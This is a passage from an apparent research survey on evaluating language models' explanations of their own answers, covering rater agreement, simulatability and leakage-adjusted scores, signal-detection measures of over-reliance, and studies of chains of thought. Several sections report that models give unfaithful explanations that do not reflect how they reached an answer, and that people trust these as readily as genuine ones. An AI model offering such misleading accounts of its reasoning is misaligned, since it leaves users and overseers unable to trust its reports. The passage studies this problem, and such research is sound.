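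$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the explanations. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Alpha can also be low when raters agree about almost everything. Wiegreffe and colleagues report an alpha of −0.01 for the grammar of GPT-3's explanations of everyday-knowledge answers, but the average rating was 1.0, the top of the scale, so nearly everyone had called nearly every sentence grammatical. Raters did disagree about whether the crowd workers' e-SNLI explanations supported the answer. Alpha was −0.12 and the average rating was only 0.2, with many ratings on both sides. To trace the argument, a user needs to judge whether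 the reasons support the answer.

Across all the qualities, alpha was 0.48 for the everyday-knowledge questions and 0.31 for the sentence pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute such figures to the subjectivity of the task. They also replaced raters whose removal substantially improved alpha. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual opinions, and it makes agreement look higher than it was in the original group. Agreement also doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since three people can all believe the same wrong account of a model.

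### What raises a score

Raters may be responding partly to how well a text is written. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, overall acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and least with new information (0.05), though none of the correlations is strong and they do not establish cause. ECQA's explanations scored higher than GPT-3's on new information (0.6 against 0.1) and support for the answer (0.7 against 0.5), but much lower on grammar (0.1 against 1.0), and raters found fewer of them acceptable. Raters also marked them down for giving too much information, perhaps because they could not see the options that the explanations were ruling out.

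A second result supports this. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a small model on raters' verdicts to pick the best of five GPT-3 explanations. All three raters accepted a randomly picked explanation for 30.6% of the everyday-knowledge questions, and the trained model's pick for 59.9%. A version of the model that saw only the explanations, without the question or the answer, reached 47.3%. The text of the explanations alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, although nobody can tell from that text whether it justifies an answer to an unseen question.

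Kayser and colleagues compared four systems, each of which generated explanations from the question, the answer and some information about the image. The table shows average scores over three datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the explanations | Information about the image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | The image itself | 79.3 |
| e-UG | A detailed representation, combined with the question | 68.5 |
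| RVT | The names of detected objects | 62.8 |
| FME | Visual features | 60.1 |
| PJ-X | Visual features | 59.2 |

RVT came second, though its explanations depended little on the picture. A version of its explanation generator that received no image information did almost as well on most automatic measures, though nobody rated its output. RVT's explanation generator also played no part in choosing the answers, which came from a separate model. FME, by contrast, was meant to base its explanations on the same visual features as its answers. Kayser and colleagues tested a simplified version of FME and did not measure faithfulness, so their ratings are not a clear comparison of a faithful system with an unfaithful one. But they do show that a system can outscore others even when its explanations depend little on the picture and are generated without information about how the answer was chosen.

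Kayser and colleagues attribute RVT's result to its language model, GPT-2, which wrote the explanations and was good at producing convincing text. Smoother sentences can't be the whole reason, because raters called 12.0% of RVT's explanations nonsensical, compared with 8.9% of PJ-X's.

### Ratings compared with performance

Researchers can find out more directly what ratings miss by giving people explanations that contain no information, which psychologists call placebic explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested them on 189 people in the United States who were learning when to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The best age depends on factors such as life expectancy and marital status.

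Participants worked through ten practice cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got no explanation. A second group got a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got a useful explanation, such as that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then did ten test cases without help.

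In the test, the group with useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. On this measure, useful explanations were clearly better than placebic ones but not clearly better than none. They were clearly better than none on the bonus participants earned for accuracy.

The abstract overstates the results when it says that users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Shymanski and colleagues used three measures, and only one showed equivalence, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. That measure was satisfaction with the AI agent, and two of its three statements were about enjoyment, which a user can feel without learning anything. Another measure had more to do with learning and included statements such as "the explanations helped me understand the cases". On that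 measure, the study showed neither that the two groups differed nor that they were equivalent.

People who did better on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful for understanding. Shymanski and colleagues take this to suggest that ratings depend on a person's success and not on the quality of the explanation. This is plausible, since participants had seen their errors before they took the survey. But the same pattern would appear if some people had learned more from the explanations than others and reported it accurately.

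In either case, people seem to judge their own understanding better after a test. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and colleagues (2021) in which users felt they understood a system even though the explanations were too limited to convey how it worked. The users rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared two common shortcuts for evaluating explanations with performance on real decisions. The shortcuts were asking people for their opinions and giving them a substitute task, such as predicting what the AI would say. Neither was a good predictor of how well people and the AI would decide together, so they recommended measuring that performance directly. Shymanski and colleagues accept this for teams of people and machines, but argue that the right measure depends on the explanation's purpose, which in their own study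 was to teach.

None of these experiments varied whether explanations were faithful, but Sharma and colleagues did in a study of people's trust in language-model responses. Palod and colleagues report that participants in that study who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. If people saw the two side by side, they could say which they trusted more, but they would still have to guess which was genuine unless the text contained a clue. Helpfulness ratings also need not match performance. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, people found chains of thought and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but those who saw chains of thought judged whether answers were right as accurately as any other group.

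### What ratings can establish

A well-run rating study can show that people find an explanation readable, see how it relates to the answer and prefer it to another. If raters can see the picture or document, the study can also show whether the explanation describes it correctly. Kayser and colleagues' raters marked 15.9% of e-UG's explanations and 25.0% of PJ-X's as untrue to the image. Such errors matter a great deal to someone who wants to trace an answer to its evidence, but a rater told to look for them will probably catch more than a user in a hurry.

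Ratings also test whether people can understand an explanation, which experiments on the model cannot do. An explanation that nobody understands cannot help anyone, however faithful it is, and finding this out from a few raters is much cheaper than running a long experiment with users. For this purpose, though, a short comprehension test would be better than asking people whether they feel they understand.

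Ratings cannot show what caused the answer, and choosing explanations by their ratings could even make them less faithful. Suppose the model in the shop example answered yes only because most questions of that form in its training data had that answer, and its explanation stated this. The explanation would be faithful, but raters deciding whether it *justifies* the answer would have to mark it down, because that pattern in the training data is no reason to think that this shop is open. They would give the sentence about the sign full marks. A filter trained on raters' judgments, like the one that Wiegreffe and colleagues built, would probably keep the sentence about the sign and discard the faithful explanation.

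## Studies of whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who has learned how a model works should be better at predicting what it will do. Prediction studies therefore test explanations by having people read them and predict the model's answers, then comparing the predictions with the model's actual answers.

### Predicting with and without explanations

Researchers call the task of predicting a model's outputs simulation. Simulatability is how well a person can do this after reading an explanation. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input, called a counterfactual input.

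Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that an explanation helped. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a person who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works. Many studies therefore have two phases. People make predictions without explanations and then with them, and the score is the gain in accuracy $A$:

$$\Delta=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}$$

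A gain of five points is harder to achieve from 90% than from 50%, so researchers sometimes divide it by the room for improvement:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 points, or 25% of the possible improvement.

People may also do better in the second phase because they have had practice or a second look at the same question. Researchers can measure this effect with a control group that never gets explanations.

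### Early studies, 2018 to 2020

The first studies mostly tested explanations other than text, on models that are now obsolete. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2018) tested whether people could predict the answers and failures of a model that answered questions about pictures. Explanations such as attention maps did not improve people's predictions, but seeing the model's actual answers to other questions did.

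Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, got a more positive result. Their 90 participants saw a picture and a question, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly before seeing its answer. Those who received explanations predicted better than a control group, but when the researchers analyzed the system's right and wrong answers separately, the improvement was statistically significant only for the wrong ones. The study had more than 10,000 trials but only 15 people in each group, and a test that treats the trials as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

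The study also can't isolate the effect of text, because only two of the five explanation groups saw textual explanations, and always together with other kinds. Participants' ratings of how helpful an explanation was didn't reliably indicate how well they predicted the system. When the system was right, people who found an explanation more helpful made better predictions, but when it was wrong, they made worse ones.

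Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five methods of explaining models that classified text or rows of a table. They chose equal numbers of inputs that the model classified correctly and incorrectly, so that people could not succeed by giving the correct answer every time. They found clear evidence that explanations helped in very few cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, helped with tables. A method that compared the input with similar examples helped people predict the model's output on an altered version of an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

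### When an explanation gives away the answer

Label leakage, which inflated the relevance ratings in VQA-E, is also a problem in forward simulation. If a model's explanation for answering that a man in a picture is playing tennis is "he is playing tennis", readers can predict the answer without learning how the model recognises sports, so a useless explanation can appear very effective.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored explanations that reveal the answer separately from those that don't, and gave the two groups equal weight. Discarding the first group would have removed many good explanations, such as "He is holding a tennis racket." They used a language model as the predictor and checked this choice in two experiments with people.

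Let $x_i$ be an input, $y_i$ the model's answer and $z_i$ the explanation, and let $s$ be the predictor's guess. An explanation leaks if the predictor can name the answer from it alone, that is, if $s(z_i)=y_i$. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ explanations, the gain is

$$G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x_i,z_i)=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the two gains:

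$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\big(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 48 | 80 | +0.40 |
| 20 non-leaking | 10 | 8 | −0.10 |
| All 100 | 58 | 88 | +0.30 |

The unadjusted gain is 0.30, but the adjusted score is $(0.40-0.10)/2=0.15$. Explanations that gave away the answer produced a gain of 0.40, while the others produced a loss of 0.10.

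The adjustment is crude when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a predictor that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the answer about half the time, and the method will count those explanations as leaking. The score is also averaged over two groups, so it depends heavily on the smaller one, which contains only 20 explanations.

### Predicting answers to other questions

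A researcher can reduce leakage by asking people to predict the model's answer to a different input from the one it explained. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They also pointed out that people should not have to read an explanation of every output to understand a model, so a good explanation should also apply to other inputs.

Their test has four steps:

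1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes follow-up questions that it might help a reader to predict.
3. People decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each follow-up question. They may add common knowledge, but where the explanation says something relevant they must go by it. If it implies no answer, the researchers discard the question.
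4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with people's predictions.

The test gives two scores. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers. If $C$ is the set of remaining follow-up questions, $h(x')$ the answer that a person infers for question $x'$ and $M(x')$ the model's answer, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=M(x')]$$

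Generality measures how varied those questions are. It is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between pairs of them:

$$\text{generality}=1-\frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x''\in C\\x'\neq x''}}\alpha(x',x'')$$

Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that "all birds can fly". Suppose the follow-up questions are whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and parrots can fly, and whether eagles eat fish. The explanation implies "yes" to the first four but nothing about the last, so that question is excluded. If the model says that sparrows and parrots can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, two of its four answers match the explanation, so precision is 0.5.

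One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of important words they share by the number that appear in either. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" have three important words between them, "penguins", "sparrows" and "fly", and share only "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. Every other pair also has a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 2/3.

Precision measures whether an explanation matches the model's answers to related questions, not whether it is true. The false explanation that all birds can fly is precise if the model also says that penguins can fly. A true explanation can still mislead readers about what the model will answer. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered "yes" and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say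 that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no".

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, on answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts and on choosing the better of two replies. The table shows precision in percent.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
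| Choosing a reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4 made the predictions for the second task, after a check that it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. The study had no phase without explanations, so it did not measure how much they helped. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect explanations that support the opposite answer.

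A chain of thought did no better than a post-hoc explanation, although only the chain of thought could have influenced the answer. This may be because a model can reason one way about Casablanca sandwiches and another about pork belly, even if its chain of thought about the sandwiches did produce its answer about them.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility. People rated the plausibility of four explanations of each answer, and their ratings correlated with precision at about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4. That agreement addresses noise in the ratings but not in precision, which was measured with a small number of follow-up questions per explanation. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that training a model to write explanations people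 like would make it more predictable. Generality did not correlate with precision either.

### Summaries and medical advice

No reader can predict the exact wording of a long answer. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore broke each explanation into small pieces and looked for those pieces in the model's next output. If a model says that its summary of a news article should give the key event, a quotation and a date, a reader can expect all three in its summary of another article that contains them. Let $U$ be the set of pieces in the explanation, and $U_{\text{out}}$ those that appear in the new output. Then

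$$\text{precision}=\frac{|U_{\text{out}}|}{|U|}$$

A summary with the event and the date but no quotation would score 2/3. For medical questions, the researchers looked for the patient's details in the new question and for the suggested treatments in the new answer.

When people did the checking, the precision of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. In a larger automated test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for news summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

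The news explanations may also have been easier for the model's output to match. The prompts told the model to keep them general, and most readers would expect a summary to include the key event even without an explanation. The study had no condition without explanations, so it did not measure what readers already expected. A separate problem with the medical scores is that the software that broke up the explanations made errors in 13 of the 30 that people checked.

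### Results from 2026

The latest studies do measure gains, but the gains vary enormously.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 students predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each of 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four each changed the original question in a specific way, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. Participants saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

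The explanations made participants much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took the comparison as proof of what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

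Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and the models gained far more than people did. The table compares their results with two other sets of results from 2026, described below.

| Study | Predictor | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | 28 people | 2.0 |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | GPT-4.1 | 14.9 (chain of thought), 15.6 (post-hoc) |
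| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | GPT-3.5 | 30.2 (chain of thought), 31.5 (post-hoc) |
| Hong and Roth, questions about a passage | GPT-5-mini | 18.4 to 24.0 (chain of thought), 2.8 to 4.5 (post-hoc) |
| Mayne and colleagues | Several language models | 3.8 to 10.8 |

Part of the gap between people and models comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, whereas models could decline, and a declined guess counted as wrong. On one set of follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 guessed 56.6% of the time without explanations and 91.4% of the time with them. Its accuracy when it guessed changed little, from 84.3% to 88.2%, but its reported score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the reported gain.

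That is still much more than people gained, so the gain must also depend on who or what makes the predictions. The people and the model agreed on only about 60% of their yes-or-no predictions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could stand in for people, because their task left less room for disagreement than guessing what a model will do. Their participants had to work out what an explanation implied and could set aside questions it did not settle.

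In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own rationales with explanations based on feature attribution. A feature-attribution method changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output to find which parts mattered most. The researchers put the results into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and then the sentences themselves. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

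A chain of thought helped most, with gains of 18.4 to 24.0 points. Quoting the most important sentence gave gains of 9.9 to 16.9 points, but naming the most important word gave almost no gain. When another model rewrote the attribution results as a fluent explanation, the gain fell to about 2 points.

The prompts that Hong and Roth publish do not give the predictor the passage, which may explain this result. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini had to guess what the passage said, so any explanation that quoted or described the passage could help it answer the follow-up question. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by about 4.5 points for one of the models. Their example of a helpful chain of thought already discusses the subject of the follow-up question and notes that the passage never mentions it. This is close to label leakage, even though the test uses a different question.

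Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations of themselves. For every frontier model they tested, its explanations helped other language models predict its behaviour. The gains were 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement, so the most helpful explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion held when they changed the predictors, the baseline and how much the counterfactual inputs could differ from the originals, and when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. Very weak models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models did not consistently explain themselves better.

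This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how models decide, but the predictors were all models, so it doesn't show that people can extract that information. How much an explanation helps probably also depends on the task. Hong and Roth found that people did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. So an explanation should help more when one criterion decides many similar cases than when each question depends on different facts, as in their yes-or-no questions.

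### Tracing one step of reasoning to another

Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested tracing more directly by asking whether readers of a chain of thought can tell which steps influenced later ones. Participants saw a question and the model's reasoning steps, with one step marked as the target and four earlier steps as candidates. They had to pick the one candidate whose removal would make the model write a different target step. They also received a hint showing what the target step would change to.

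People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions where many participants agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Readers thus shared an understanding of how the reasoning fit together, but it usually led them to predict the model's behavior incorrectly.

Readers may still have followed the argument correctly. If a model states a premise twice, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the conclusion logically depends on that premise. Removing a step that the model used may also change nothing if the model can get the same information from the question. But the result shows that understanding the argument was not enough to tell which written steps influenced others, let alone to trace the computation behind them.

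### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person predicts the model's outputs from its explanations. But people can predict a model's outputs correctly without knowing what causes them.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers by teaching her about the problem instead of the model. If it teaches her the relevant chemistry, and she assumes that the model usually gets chemistry right, her predictions will improve even if the explanation has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, show how much information about a problem a chain of thought can carry. They gave five open models the same reasoning text for medical calculations, after another model had removed any explicit statement of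 the answer. The models then agreed with each other up to 66% of the time, compared with 25% at baseline, sometimes on a wrong answer.

Researchers can test for this by showing the predictor an explanation from a different model, as Hong and Roth did with their questions about passages. One model's chain of thought raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other models' answers. At most about a quarter of the gain was specific to the model that wrote the explanation. Researchers who only compared explanations with no explanation would attribute the whole gain to understanding the model.

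A reader can also predict a model's answers correctly from a false explanation. If the shop model always answers yes but its explanations attribute the answer to the sign, a reader who believes them will correctly predict its answers to ten more photographs of open signs. The follow-up inputs therefore have to include some, such as a photograph of a closed sign, for which the stated reason and other likely causes would lead to different answers.

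Researchers can learn more from wrong predictions. If an explanation clearly implies "yes" and the model keeps answering "no", the explanation does not state a rule the model generally follows. It may still be true of the original answer, and the model may be following the rule with different background beliefs. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model that answers that omnivores can use chopsticks might answer that pigs can't, because it hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores. A mismatch can also occur by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one mismatch proves little. Researchers can run each input several times and compare the explanation with how often the model gives each answer.

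A faithful explanation may not improve readers' predictions, either because they could already predict the model or because they cannot follow the explanation, as with a printout of every arithmetic operation.

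## Experiments on telling right answers from wrong ones

Users usually have to decide whether to accept the one answer in front of them, and rarely need to predict what the model would answer to a different question. To study this decision, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with or without explanations, and ask them to accept or reject each one. They can also measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept a wrong answer.

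Like other user studies, these experiments can show whether explanations help people trace an answer to its evidence or check the argument for it, but not whether people can trace the model's computation.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), or make them more likely to accept any answer. Overall accuracy does not separate these two effects. In the invented results below, the last two columns show how often people make the correct decision.

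| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 40% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| With explanations | 80% | 63% | 58.5% | 75.7% |

If the model is right 90% of the time, explanations seem to improve people's decisions by almost 16 points. But people also accept many more wrong answers, and they could have scored 90% by accepting every answer without reading it.

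Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two effects. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts the answer if this impression is above her threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones. If $H$ is the share of right answers that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

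$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)\approx 1$ and $z(0.16)\approx -1$. The result, $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. It is 0 when people accept both equally often. A second number describes the threshold:

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

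A negative $c$ means that people lean towards accepting answers. In the invented example, explanations lower $c$ from 0 to −0.59 but leave $d'$ at 0.51, so people become less strict without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Over-reliance in earlier experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave 1,626 people help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On every task, people helped by the system did better than people or the system alone. But explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the system's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was right, so the gains when it was right and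 the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. Only the LSAT questions came with written explanations, while the reviews had highlighted words. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that language models' written explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right when GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation had reached the right verdict and when it had not.

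| What participants saw with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. However, the claim-only group did not see GPT-3.5's verdict either, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the verdict.

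Arguments for both sides seem to reduce over-reliance by making people less inclined to agree with GPT-3.5, but they hardly improve people's ability to tell when it is right. To compare the groups, we can count how often participants agreed with the verdict of the ordinary explanation, even if they never saw it. Readers of that explanation agreed with 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.74. Readers of both sides agreed with 73% and 44%, which gives a $d'$ of 0.76. Among people who saw only one kind of material, $d'$ was highest for readers of the Wikipedia passages, at 0.91, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for readers of the explanation. With 16 people in each group, these differences are uncertain.

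When people did catch a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could see this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

Explanations can also make people more confident just by being longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. They measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one:

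$$\text{AUC}=P(C_{\text{right}}>C_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $C$ is a participant's estimate, and guessing scores 0.5. With the models' default explanations, people scored 0.59 to 0.60, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 0.32 to 0.37 under the bell-curve assumption. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

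In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how confident it sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no rationale.

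Both scores are low partly because each answer appeared with "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" wordings, regardless of the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the default explanations. A truthful statement of uncertainty can apparently help people who can't check the reasons.

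### Five kinds of text alongside an answer

Those experiments used models from before 2025, and none showed people a reasoning model's chain of thought. Palod and colleagues, whose helpfulness ratings were discussed earlier, tested this on high-school graduates who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but would probably struggle with the problems. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

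Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, four answered correctly and four wrongly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were a random selection. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of their basic pay, so they had a reason to read carefully. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
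- the answer with R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with a summary of that chain of thought, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, a post-hoc argument by DeepSeek V3 that the answer was right
- the answer with DeepSeek V3's post-hoc arguments both for and against it

The table gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report and the values of $d'$ and $c$ calculated from those rates. "False trust" is their own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

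| Text shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

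Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increase false trust, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures contradict both claims. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same background. Discrimination, measured by $d'$, was higher with every kind of text than with the answer alone, and about as high with the full chain of thought as with arguments on both sides.

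Arguments on both sides, the reasoning summary and the full chain of thought each led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the full chain of thought reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The paper also states that only arguments on both sides had this effect, which these results contradict.

Palod and colleagues are right that some texts made people more accepting. Participants accepted 57.3% of all answers shown alone, but 64.5% with a chain of thought and 66.0% with a one-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points. Arguments on both sides look safest when a wrong answer could do serious damage, because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them. But under the signal-detection model, readers of a chain of thought could do equally well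 if they were stricter.

These comparisons are all uncertain. The largest difference in $d'$ (0.16 versus 0.57) has a standard error of about 0.26 even assuming all the judgements are independent, so it could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that any of the texts helped, but it also doesn't support the claim that chains of thought make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

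Participants rated one-sided explanations the most helpful, followed by arguments on both sides (72.4% favourable ratings), summaries (64.0%) and full chains of thought. These ratings did not consistently reflect how well people had judged the answers. When people called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers but judged 66.7% correctly. People gave this rating after deciding about the answer, so some may have called a chain of thought unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

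For the post-hoc texts, the relationship was reversed, and people judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. With arguments on both sides, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they did not. With one-sided explanations, the figures were 59.6% and 50.0%.

### Balanced verifiability

A justification can look effective because the answers it accompanies were easy to judge anyway. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a score called balanced verifiability, which takes account of how a rater judges the answer without the justification. The rater may be a person or a language model. Combining that first verdict with whether the answer is right gives four groups of cases:

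| The answer is | Verdict from the answer alone | Correct verdict with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Change to reject |
| Wrong | Reject | Still reject |
| Right | Reject | Change to accept |
| Right | Accept | Still accept |

Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the first verdict was correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the verdict with the justification is correct. The score is the average of the accuracy rates in the four groups:

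$$v_{\text{bal}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\mathbb{E}\big[c_j\mid G=g,\ c_0=k\big]$$

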